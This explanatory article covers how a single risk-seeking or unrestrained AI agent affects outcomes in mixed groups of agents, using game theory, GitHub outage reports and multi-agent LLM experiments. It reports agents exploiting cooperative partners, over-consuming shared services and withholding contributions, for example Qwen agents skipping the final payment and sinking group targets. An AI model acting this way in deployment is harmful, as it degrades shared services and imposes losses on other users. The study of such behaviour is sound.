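# How one risk-seeking agent shapes outcomes in mixed populations of AI systems

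## What it means for one agent to decide a group's outcome

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. It plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and agents from different developers increasingly interact in the same markets and use the same services. A mixed population is a set of interacting agents that run on different models or have different dispositions. The outcome for the group depends on its members' separate choices. The least restrained agent is the member that takes the most dangerous action or contributes least to the protection everyone shares. Its choice sometimes decides the outcome for the whole group, though in other cases the other agents contain its effects.

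The code-hosting service GitHub is one place where agents from several labs work side by side. On 4 February 2026, GitHub opened its platform to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which now run alongside its own Copilot agent. GitHub's *Pick your agent* suggests assigning several agents to one task and comparing the results.

Services like this protect themselves with rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given period. On 9 April 2026, a single installation triggered one of GitHub's limits, and a bug applied that limit to every user (GitHub, 2026). An updated client program was also sending three to four times the usual traffic to an internal endpoint, which used up the limit faster. About 84 percent of requests to start a Copilot coding-agent session were delayed, and the wait, normally 15 to 40 seconds, reached 54 minutes.

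No agent chose any of that, but suppose the heavy user could choose how much to consume. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants, each working for a different person, that share one rate-limited service. Each assistant can consume aggressively for its user or hold back to keep the service available. If too many consume aggressively, throttling slows everyone down. The assistants don't know who the others are and can't communicate to agree on a norm.

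*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives an example in which agents share a fixed daily pool of credits. The agents exhaust the pool well before it resets, and those that used few credits stall along with those that used many. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't fix this, because if an organisation configures its agents to respect the resource, less scrupulous agents will soon take more than they do.

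One aggressive agent could slow a hundred others by an amount nobody notices, or stop them all.

### Games, payoffs and welfare

In game theory, a game describes who chooses, what each participant can do, and the payoff each receives for every combination of choices. A payoff might be money, finished tasks or a score. In the game below, two assistants, A and B, share a service, and each can hold back or press. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

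| | B holds back | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents holding back is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by pressing. Both pressing is an equilibrium, because an agent that backs off alone drops from 1 to 0, and it is the only equilibrium in this table. Welfare is the group's total or average payoff. The total is 6 when both hold back, 4 when one presses and 2 when both press, so the only equilibrium has the lowest welfare.

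Some agents can earn high payoffs while group welfare is low, though these need not be the aggressive agents. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a game in which agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit from a service of fixed capacity, and are penalized if they request when the service overloads. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a game of this type with seven small language models. When the service could handle only one request per round, it overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, while one bloc of agents won 84.2 percent of the time.

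In an overloaded round, Johnson's game rewards the agents that stayed away and penalises those that made requests. The frequent winners must therefore have held back most of the time, while the agents that kept requesting caused the overload and were penalised for it. Johnson's models have at most 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to today's agents. The scoring rule still limits Reid and colleagues' argument, because restrained agents lose out when overuse harms everyone but can come out ahead when it harms only the agents that overused.

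In self-play, every agent is a copy of the same model. These agents can still behave differently, because instructions can give the copies different dispositions. Willis and colleagues, for example, asked each of three models to write strategies under a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction, then combined that model's strategies in varying proportions, in groups of 4 to 256.

In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows and pays out equally to all. Welfare for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed when only around 40 percent of the strategies were Collective. This suggests that the collapse required a selfish majority, not just one selfish agent.

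### Four reasons for low restraint

An agent can be the least restrained member of its group for quite different reasons.

A risk-seeking agent may have a taste for gambles. Economists model choice under uncertainty by giving each outcome a utility, multiplying it by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) explains that a concave utility curve produces risk-averse choices, while a convex one, in which each additional unit of payoff is worth more to the agent than the one before, produces risk-taking.

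An agent is risk-seeking if it prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average payoff for certain. One example is an agent with the convex utility function u(x) = x², where x is the number of finished tasks. If this agent is offered either 50 finished tasks for certain or a coin flip between 80 tasks and none, it chooses the coin flip, because the expected utility is 80²/2 = 3,200, compared with 50² = 2,500 for the certain option. The coin flip averages only 40 tasks, so an agent that cares only about the average would take the 50.

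An agent with no taste for gambles may still place a high value on winning relative to avoiding disaster. Suppose pressing leads to disaster with probability p and to a win otherwise, while holding back leads to neither. An agent that goes by averages presses when (1 − p) × (value of winning) exceeds p × (loss from disaster). If p is 10 percent and a win is worth 1, the agent holds back when the loss from disaster is 20, because 0.9 is less than 2. It presses when the loss is only 5, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. An agent with ordinary preferences could have the lower figure because others bear most of the damage.

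Underestimating the probability of disaster has the same effect. If disaster still counts as a loss of 20 but the agent believes that p is 2 percent, it weighs an expected gain of 0.98 against an expected loss of 0.4, and it presses. Better information could change this agent's choice, but it wouldn't change the choice of an agent that already has the odds right and doesn't much mind the disaster.

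An agent's disregard for others can also harm a group, even when nothing is uncertain. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, each agent either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the contributions are doubled and split equally among all members. If all four members of a group contribute, each receives 2. If one stops, it receives 2.5 and the other three receive 1.5 each. It gains 0.5, while the others lose 1.5 in total. The agent would have kept contributing if it had given the others' payoffs more than a third of the weight it gave its own.

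These agents all press, so they look the same from the outside. Even a question designed to measure risk tolerance can fail to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues gave several models a standard financial questionnaire, in which one item offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 and a 5 percent chance of $100,000. The last option earns the highest risk score, but it also has the highest average payoff, $5,000, so a risk-neutral agent would pick it too. Pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs are a better test, and Wang and colleagues also used some of those.

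In some experiments, researchers set the reason for an agent's choices in advance. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) assigned each copy of Llama-3.3-70B a persona that stated an attitude to risk, then paired the copies in a foraging game where richer locations carried a higher chance of a predator attack. To check that the personas worked, the researchers estimated each agent's risk preference from its individual choices. The estimates rose in the intended order across the eight versions of the persona. Willis and colleagues used words such as "altruistic" and "self-interested" to set an agent's regard for others instead of its attitude to risk.

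A game can also be designed to rule out certain motives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which a group must raise a target sum or risk a collective loss, and varied that risk. When the risk is zero, contributing can't raise an agent's own payoff, so well-judged self-interest can't explain why an agent contributes.

But experiments often record only that a model pressed, escalated or gave nothing, not why. In those cases, "least restrained" is the right description, because the results don't show whether the model was seeking risk.

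The agent that decides a group's outcome may have no motive. During a GitHub outage on 17 August 2026, the least restrained participant was the code editor VS Code, which has no preferences. A bug made it repeat failed requests over and over. Traffic to one internal service rose from a normal 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000, according to GitHub figures quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026). The extra traffic slowed the service's recovery, according to GitHub's availability report for August.

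### One reckless agent in three games

The table below pairs a reckless agent with a self-interested partner in three classic games. The reckless agent always takes the action with the highest possible payoff and ignores all other payoffs. Its partner knows what the reckless agent will do and picks its own best reply. In each game, two cautious agents would get 3 each. Where the actions differ, the payoff of the agent taking the bold action comes first.

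| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One bold, one cautious | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Both bold | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Partner's best reply to the reckless agent | Bold | Cautious | Bold |
| Change in total welfare from both cautious | 6 to 2 | 6 to 5 | 6 to 8 |

The shared-service game described earlier is a prisoner's dilemma, with pressing as the bold action. If the partner holds back regardless, because of its training or instructions, the reckless agent exploits it and gets 4 while the partner gets nothing. If the partner responds in its own interest, both get 1. Pressing gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so a self-interested agent would press even if it weren't reckless. The reckless agent therefore makes a difference only if the others were holding back for some reason other than their own payoff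 in that round.

Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Its payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the 0 and the 1 swapped, so a collision is now worse than yielding. This reverses the partner's best reply to an agent that is certain to press. Yielding now earns 1 and pressing earns 0, so the partner yields. The game has two equilibria in which each agent settles on one action, one where A presses and B yields, and one where the roles are reversed. A reckless agent gets the equilibrium it prefers by being predictable. It loses this advantage if the partner doesn't expect it to press, or if the partner is just as reckless, in which case both get 0.

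In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hare is worth 3 for certain, while hunting the stag is worth 4 if the partner joins and 0 if not. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, and cautious agents can end up in the second. An agent that maximizes its average payoff hunts the stag only if it thinks its partner is more than 75 percent likely to join. The risk-seeking agent with u(x) = x² needs only about 56 percent. Once its partner expects it to hunt the stag, the partner's best reply is to join. Each then gets 4, rather than the 3 that each of two cautious agents would get from hunting hares.

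Why an agent is reckless matters much more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent may start the hunt because it likes gambles or because it underestimates the chance that its partner will stay home. Disregard for others doesn't make an agent more likely to hunt, because neither hunter has to sacrifice anything for the other's sake. If the partner does stay home, only the agent that went hunting is worse off.

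These two-player games exaggerate a single agent's influence, since each player is half the group. In a larger population, one agent's influence depends heavily on how the system connects it to the others. GitHub's availability report for June 2026 describes a flood of abusive automated traffic on 8 June. About 17 percent of signed-out requests to the affected pages timed out, with a peak of roughly 34 percent. Signed-in users were unaffected because a separate pool of servers handles signed-out traffic. In April, by contrast, a limit triggered by one installation had delayed users across the whole service. Which features of an interaction give one agent that much influence over all the others?

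## How separate choices combine: weakest-link, best-shot and threshold rules

How much one agent can change the outcome depends first on how the system combines the agents' separate choices. Suppose ten agents guard a database they all rely on, and agent i takes a level of care xᵢ from 0 to 10. The table gives four rules for turning the ten levels of care into one level of protection, and shows the result of each rule for three groups of agents.

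| Rule | Group's protection | All ten give 10 | Nine give 10, one gives 2 | One gives 10, nine give 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ | 100 | 92 | 28 |
| Weakest-link | min(x₁, …, x₁₀) | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Best-shot | max(x₁, …, x₁₀) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold | Full if the sum is at least 95, otherwise none | Full | None | None |

*Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) credits the weakest-link rule to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who compared it with the best-shot rule and the ordinary sum in 1983.

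When the agents' efforts are added together, one careless agent reduces the group's protection by 8 percent. Under the weakest-link rule, it reduces protection by 80 percent, and the other nine agents can't make up the difference however careful they are. Under the best-shot rule, it doesn't reduce protection at all. Under the threshold rule, the result depends on the target, since a total of 92 meets a target of 90 but not one of 95.

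Barbieri and Malueg illustrate the weakest-link rule with two countries that each try to keep a common enemy from acquiring advanced weapons. The enemy goes to the least guarded source and, once armed, may strike either country. Ten agents that hold copies of the same password are in a similar position if an intruder can find out which one guards it worst.

The weakest-link rule for care is equivalent to a best-shot rule for recklessness. If an agent's recklessness is rᵢ = 10 − xᵢ, where xᵢ is its care, then the lowest care in the group equals 10 minus the highest recklessness. Saying that the least careful agent sets the level of safety is therefore the same as saying that the most reckless agent sets the level of danger. It is good that a single agent's action is enough when the action is spotting a flaw, but bad when it is leaking a password.

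When breaches happen by accident, rather than through an intruder who looks for the weakest point, every agent adds to the risk. If agent i causes a breach with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For ten agents with a risk of 0.1 percent each, the total is about 1 percent. If one of the ten has a risk of 20 percent instead, the total is nearly 21 percent, almost all of it due to that agent. But a hundred careful agents at 0.1 percent each produce a risk of 9.5 percent, so in a large population the most reckless member matters less than it would under a strict weakest-link rule.

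### Protection set by the lowest effort

Economists study the weakest-link rule with the minimum-effort game. In one version, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives 2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

Every common effort level is an equilibrium of this game. If all ten players choose 6, each gets 2 × 6 − 6 = 6. A player that moves up to 7 gets 2 × 6 − 7 = 5, because the minimum stays at 6. A player that moves down to 5 lowers the minimum to 5 and gets 2 × 5 − 5 = 5. The same reasoning works at every level from 0 to 10, so there are eleven equilibria. Unequal efforts are never an equilibrium, because any player above the minimum could reduce its effort to the minimum without changing the reward. Each player's payoff ranges from 0 in the worst equilibrium to 10 in the best.

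If one player instead chooses 2 while the other nine choose 10, the nine get 2 × 2 − 10 = −6 each and the low player gets 2, so the group's total falls from 100 to −52. The low player loses too, because it would have got 10 by matching the others. A self-interested agent therefore has no reason to undercut partners it trusts to choose 10, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent gains by exploiting cautious partners. If the nine know that one player will choose 2, their best reply is to choose 2 themselves, and everyone gets 2.

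One reason to choose low effort is doubt that everyone else will choose high effort. Suppose the only options are 0 and 10. A player that chooses 10 gets 10 if all nine others do the same and −10 otherwise, while a player that chooses 0 gets 0 for certain. Choosing 10 is better on average only if the chance that all nine others choose 10 is above one half. If each does so independently with probability q, that chance is q⁹, so q must be above about 93 percent. The threshold for q would be 50 percent with one partner and about 99.3 percent with 99. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, uses similar reasoning to explain why most people choose high effort in small groups but not in large ones.

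As in the stag hunt, a risk-seeking agent is more likely to cooperate. Suppose each player starts with 10 and can either keep it or contribute it, a gamble that ends with either 20 or nothing. The risk-seeking agent with utility u(x) = x² contributes if each partner is more than about 86 percent likely to do the same. A risk-averse agent with utility √x needs about 96 percent. The most risk-averse agent may therefore contribute the least to shared protection.

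Effort may also cost one agent more than the others. An agent that pays 3 per unit of effort, when each unit can earn it at most 2, chooses 0 whatever it expects its partners to do. Reassuring it about their effort won't change its choice, but paying it could. If this agent moved from 0 to 10 along with everyone else, it would lose 10 and the other nine would gain a total of 90, so they could cover its loss and still have 80 left.

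*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments in which people played the minimum-effort game. According to Crawford, groups of 14 to 16 chose efforts from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, and learned the group's minimum after each round. Each person's payoff per round, in dollars, was 0.2 × minimum − 0.1 × own effort + 0.6. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 when the group's minimum was 1 earned $0.10.

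In the first round, 31 percent of the players chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. Efforts in the large groups still fell towards the lowest level. When the same people played in pairs, with a new partner each round, their efforts showed little or no trend.

Crawford explains the decline with a model of learning. Each player's next effort is a weighted average of its own last effort and the last announced minimum, plus random variation. When players' efforts differ, the minimum is below the average, so each announcement pulls the average down. New variation then puts a few players below the previous minimum, so the next announced minimum is lower still. The decline stops once players can predict one another and the variation disappears.

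A related experiment suggests that the rule caused the decline. When van Huyck and colleagues made payoffs depend on the median effort in groups of nine, every group settled at its own first-round median. Initial efforts were roughly similar in the two experiments, so a difference in people's willingness to cooperate is unlikely to explain why effort declined in only one of them.

Selecting members by auction also helped. In a later experiment, 18 people bid for nine places in the median game. All eight auctioned groups reached the highest effort within three to five rounds, while none of six groups without an auction had done so. The bidding pushed the price so high that players could recover it only if everyone chose the highest effort, and paying it showed the others what a player intended. These auctions used the median rule, so they don't show that screening would raise effort in a group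 whose result depends on its lowest effort.

Language models do much better in this game, at least when playing with copies of themselves. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) in five-round runs of the ten-player game described above. They found that 64 percent of the results were within 20 percent of the best possible effort. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium, as the paper's text states, but a summary table in the paper lists only zero, which is the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safest choice for a player unsure of the others.

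Since 10 is also an equilibrium, a model that expects its copies to choose 10 does best by choosing 10, even if it is unwilling to sacrifice anything. Some of the small models averaged between 9.9 and 10, while several larger ones, including Llama 3.3 70B, averaged between 6.1 and 9.5. But in another game, where restraint was best for the group, the same small models took almost the maximum from a shared pool. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fail to tell the games apart and default to extreme choices.

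Self-play also doesn't show what would happen in a mixed group. If an agent that chooses 6 joined nine that choose 10, and none of them changed its choice, each of the nine would get a payoff of 2 instead of 10.

Kumar and colleagues also had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that chose higher efforts in the game wrote slightly more accurate reports. An increase of one standard deviation in effort was associated with an increase of 0.019 in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

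In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) put four older models from different labs into a stag hunt that succeeded only if all four joined. Each player received 10 for a successful stag hunt, 3 for hunting hares and nothing for joining a failed stag hunt. The four succeeded in 77 percent of rounds and earned an average of 8.0 a round. When the researchers made one of them hunt hares every time, success fell to zero, as it had to under this rule. The other three then earned an average of 1.5 a round, half of what they could have earned by hunting hares themselves.

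Agents can avoid that extra loss by matching the lowest effort they expect from the others. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play a game with efforts from 0 to 5 and a payoff of 3 × minimum − 2 × own effort. Each model saw an announced effort for every player, including itself, and then chose its real effort. Suppose a model has announced 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2. If the others do as they announced, the model's payoff is −4 if it keeps to 5, but 2 if it drops to 2, and the drop doesn't reduce anyone else's payoff.

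Models passed up such harmless gains more often in this game than in any of the other five in the study. They rarely did so in games with only two options, so Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of the calculation. Newer models may do the calculation more reliably.

### Thresholds and spare capacity

If each agent either contributes or doesn't, then under a threshold rule the group succeeds when at least k of its n members contribute. Best-shot and weakest-link are the special cases k = 1 and k = n. The game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, where a group has to raise a target sum, is a threshold game with contributions of varying size.

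One agent decides the result only when exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. The table shows how often this happens in a group of ten if each agent independently contributes with a probability of 80 percent.

| Contributors needed | Chance of success | Chance of success if one agent never contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 67.8% | 43.6% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 0% |

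The holdout barely matters when the group needs five contributors. It does the most damage when the group needs eight, the number that contribute on average. When the group needs all ten, the holdout makes failure certain, but the group would usually fail without it too. When a group depends on every member and its members are all somewhat unreliable, removing the worst one won't make the group reliable.

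A designer could limit any one agent's influence by giving the group more members than it needs. But these figures hold only if agents still contribute 80 percent of the time when they know others can do the job.

### Protection that needs only one agent

Andreas Diekmann called this difficulty the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose n agents notice signs of a security flaw. Any of them can investigate and report it, but an agent that does so loses c, perhaps through a delay to its own task. If at least one agent does, all of them gain b.

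Let q be the probability that each agent stays silent. An agent that raises the alarm gets b − c. An agent that stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 others stay silent, so on average it gets b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Agents are willing to do either when these payoffs are equal, which happens when qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that nobody raises the alarm is qⁿ, or (c/b) raised to the power n/(n − 1).

Adding agents that could raise the alarm makes it less likely that any of them will. If an agent loses one tenth as much by raising the alarm as it gains when any agent raises it, two agents each raise it 90 percent of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1 percent. With ten agents, each raises it only about 23 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 8 percent. That chance approaches 10 percent as the group grows.

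Free-riding is a milder problem under the weakest-link rule, where an agent that gives less lowers its own protection along with everyone else's.

The calculation describes the equilibrium in which all agents behave alike. There are also n equilibria in which one agent always raises the alarm and the rest rely on it. To reach one of these, the agents need a way to decide who acts, such as a rota or an assigned role.

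Copies of one model may struggle to coordinate under a best-shot rule when they can't communicate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put four to six copies of a model into one-round games with no communication and told each copy that the others ran the same model. They compared the group's payoff with the worst equilibrium in which all players behave alike. In games with two options, none of the 11 open-weight models beat that benchmark under a best-shot rule, while all 11 beat it under a threshold rule.

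Sinishaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-player games, and suggest that identical reasoning helps copies choose the same action but hinders them when they need to choose different ones. The 11 models had at most 14 billion parameters. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in two-player games that call for different actions, but the researchers did not test them in larger groups because of the cost.

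In a mixed population, differences between agents can determine which of them acts. If one agent always investigates, because its developer trained it to or because it can do so easily, the reckless members do no harm, but the group then depends on how well that agent investigates. Suppose it misses one flaw in twenty. A second investigation would be worth at most 0.05b to any other agent and would cost 0.1b, so no self-interested agent would make one, even though it could be worth 0.5b to ten agents together, five times its cost.

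Different models may also overlook different flaws. If each of ten agents has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 97 percent. Ten copies that all overlook the same flaws would have only a 30 percent chance of finding it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Independent judgement is less desirable when one agent's mistake is enough to harm everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge it imperfectly. Any member can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery, and does so if they estimate that the act's value is above zero. A larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates the value of a harmful act and goes ahead with it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the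 unilateralist's curse.

In their model, the act has a true value V, and each agent's estimate is V plus an independent random error. F(d) is the probability that an error is below d. An agent mistakes a harmful act for a good one if its error is larger than −V, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the act is worth −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

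None of these agents is selfish, risk-seeking or biased. The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value, and the highest estimate determines the outcome. The least restrained agent is whichever one makes the largest error in the act's favour, and it will probably be a different agent next time. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the same problem in auctions, the winner's curse, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

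An agent that is always too optimistic makes things worse. If one of the five overrates every act by 1 on average, it favours this act half the time, and the chance that someone acts rises from 58 to 75 percent. But removing it would not solve the problem, because at least one of the four remaining unbiased agents would still act about half the time.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Copies of one model probably share many errors, and if they shared all of them, five copies would go ahead 16 percent of the time, the same as one. Self-play could therefore make a group look safer than a mixed population whose members are each just as accurate.

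The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an act. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. If an act is worth +1 and five agents with the same error distribution must all approve it, at least one blocks it 58 percent of the time.

### Remedies and the cost of deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, require a higher estimate before acting, or leave the decision to an existing authority, a designated member or a vote. The table shows some of these remedies applied to the five agents above, with unanimous approval added for comparison.

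| How the five agents decide | Act worth −1 goes ahead | Act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent acts if its estimate is above 0 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any agent acts if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One designated agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Every agent must approve | under 0.1% | 42% |

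Pooling estimates works best here, but it isn't always possible. The agents may not know who the others are, and if they disagree about whether to release dangerous information, sharing it for discussion may itself cause the harm.

Agents don't need to communicate to set a higher bar for acting. For acts whose values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best bar is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

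The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains the reasoning behind such caution. An agent's decision to act matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably saw evidence against acting. Suppose five agents are considering an act that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and each gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. If every agent with a favourable hint acts, 83 percent of harmful acts go ahead. But an agent with a favourable hint should recognise that its choice matters only if the other four had unfavourable ones. The act then has a 7 percent chance of being good, so the agent should hold back.

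If all five reason this way, there is no equilibrium in which everyone always acts on a favourable hint. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each acts on such a hint about 42 percent of the time. Harmful acts then go ahead in 49 percent of cases instead of 83, and good ones in 82 percent instead of nearly all. Even ideal reasoning therefore only weakens the curse, and it requires each agent to know roughly how many others could act and to trust them to reason the same way. Bostrom and colleagues suspect this is usually too much to ask of people.

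Deferring to the group can block acts that should happen. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has mostly been beneficial, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether history supports their principle.

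"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. A vote could include outsiders affected by the act, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. And if past societies were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have helped offset that, but that doesn't mean it would help a group without the same bias.

Majority voting is also less reliable than it appears in the table if the voters share a bias. Suppose an act is worth +1, but four of the five agents underrate it by 2. The fifth favours the act 84 percent of the time, yet a majority approves it only about 10 percent of the time. Models trained on similar data could easily share such a bias. It makes more sense to let any single agent raise an alarm, because a mistaken alarm does little harm. The case for requiring several approvals is strongest when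 the act is dangerous and hard to undo.

A voluntary agreement to vote also does little to stop an agent that ignores the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to accept a majority decision, while the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. With the numbers in the table, one holdout raises the chance that the harmful act goes ahead from 3 percent to 17 percent, about what it would be if the holdout decided alone.

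## What happens when one member of a cooperative group is replaced

The calculations for the unilateralist's curse assume that every agent's behaviour is fixed in advance. In a real group, the other members may notice a holdout and make up for it, copy it or give up. Researchers can observe these reactions with a seat replacement, an experiment that swaps one member of a group for a different agent and leaves the rest unchanged. Results vary widely, from an experiment in which a single newcomer ruined every group it joined to one in which the newcomer almost always cooperated.

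### A shared fund with a target

The largest set of replacements comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, which uses a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and privately pays 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. After each round, everyone sees what each player paid but has to work out the total themselves. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps whatever they didn't pay. If it falls short, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

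An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If the other five pay theirs, a player that also pays ends with 20 for certain. One that never pays makes the group miss the target and ends with 40 only if disaster doesn't strike, an average of 40(1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster. Paying is therefore better when p is above one half. Below that, the whole group would do better to pay nothing and accept the risk.

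The researchers used one model from each of five developers and ran 3,950 games. All six seats held the same model in 1,450 games, and one model played with five scripted partners in 1,000. The other 1,500 games combined two models in every possible split of the six seats. Each split has 30 games, ten at each risk level (p = 10, 50 or 90 percent). The table shows how often groups reached the target when one seat held a different model.

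| Model | Six copies | Five copies and one Qwen3-235B | One copy and five Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Six copies of Qwen3-235B never reached the target in 60 games. Each copy typically contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth.

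Gemini agents paid exactly 2 in almost every round, so a group of six Gemini agents reached the target of 120 exactly. In mixed groups, the fund often stood at 108 before the last round, so six payments of 2 would have completed it. At that point, Qwen paid nothing in 92 percent of its decisions, and Gemini paid nothing in 0.1 percent. All 30 groups with two Qwen agents among the six failed to reach the target.

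Every agent could see every payment, but the Gemini agents had no warning of what would happen in the tenth round because payments had been equal in the first nine. Any one of them could have covered the gap by paying 4.

At a risk of 90 percent, replacing one Gemini agent with a Qwen agent cut the remaining Gemini agents' average payoff from 20 to 9.2. The Qwen agent averaged 9.5, so it lost about as much as its partners.

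These numbers show that payments fell short, but they don't show that any agent was risk-seeking. Before the last round, an agent that has paid its share so far holds 22 units. If the others are about to pay, paying too leaves it with 20 for certain. Skipping the payment leaves it with 22 or nothing, which averages 19.8 if the risk of losing everything is 10 percent, 11 if it is 50 percent and 2.2 if it is 90 percent. An agent that maximizes its average payoff would pay at all three risk levels. The risk-seeking agent with utility u(x) = x² would skip the payment at 10 percent and pay at the other two.

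Qwen's behaviour fits neither pattern. Groups that mixed it with Gemini succeeded in 8 to 10 percent of games at every risk level. In self-play, Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when equal shares from the others would have been enough. The researchers conclude that it was responding to which round it was. The habit also depends on the prompt. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, the Qwen agents paid an average of 34.7 units each and their groups reached the target.

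### Groups with something to spare

Claude Haiku agents contributed about 21 units each, so a group of six had roughly 5 units more than it needed. This surplus covered the 2 units that one Qwen agent usually withheld, and groups with two Qwen agents still succeeded in 28 of 30 games. Grok agents contributed about 35 units each, so their groups had a much larger surplus.

Replacing one member can also rescue a group. If five Qwen agents pay 18 each, the sixth player has to pay 30, which is more than an equal share but less than the 40 it holds. A Gemini agent that paid its usual 20 left the group short, but a Grok agent usually paid enough. At a risk of 90 percent, replacing one Qwen agent with a Grok agent raised the Qwen agents' average payoff from 2.2 to 13.5. The Grok agent got 8.8, about a third less than the Qwen agents.

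This was probably not a deliberate rescue, because Grok overpaid in almost every setting, even after the fund had reached its target. All-Grok groups lost 80 percent of the payoff they could have earned.

One agent's extra payments don't always give the group a margin over the target, because the others may pay less. Groups made up only of GPT-5.6 Luna agents reached the target in 78 percent of games. When a Grok agent replaced one member, the rate was 77 percent, because the five remaining GPT agents paid 18.7 units each instead of nearly 20. When a Claude Haiku agent replaced one member, the rate fell to 53 percent, even though the Haiku agent paid 21.4 units, more than the agent it replaced. Several GPT agents may have responded to the same spare units by each skipping a payment, since GPT agents mostly skipped when their payment didn't seem necessary.

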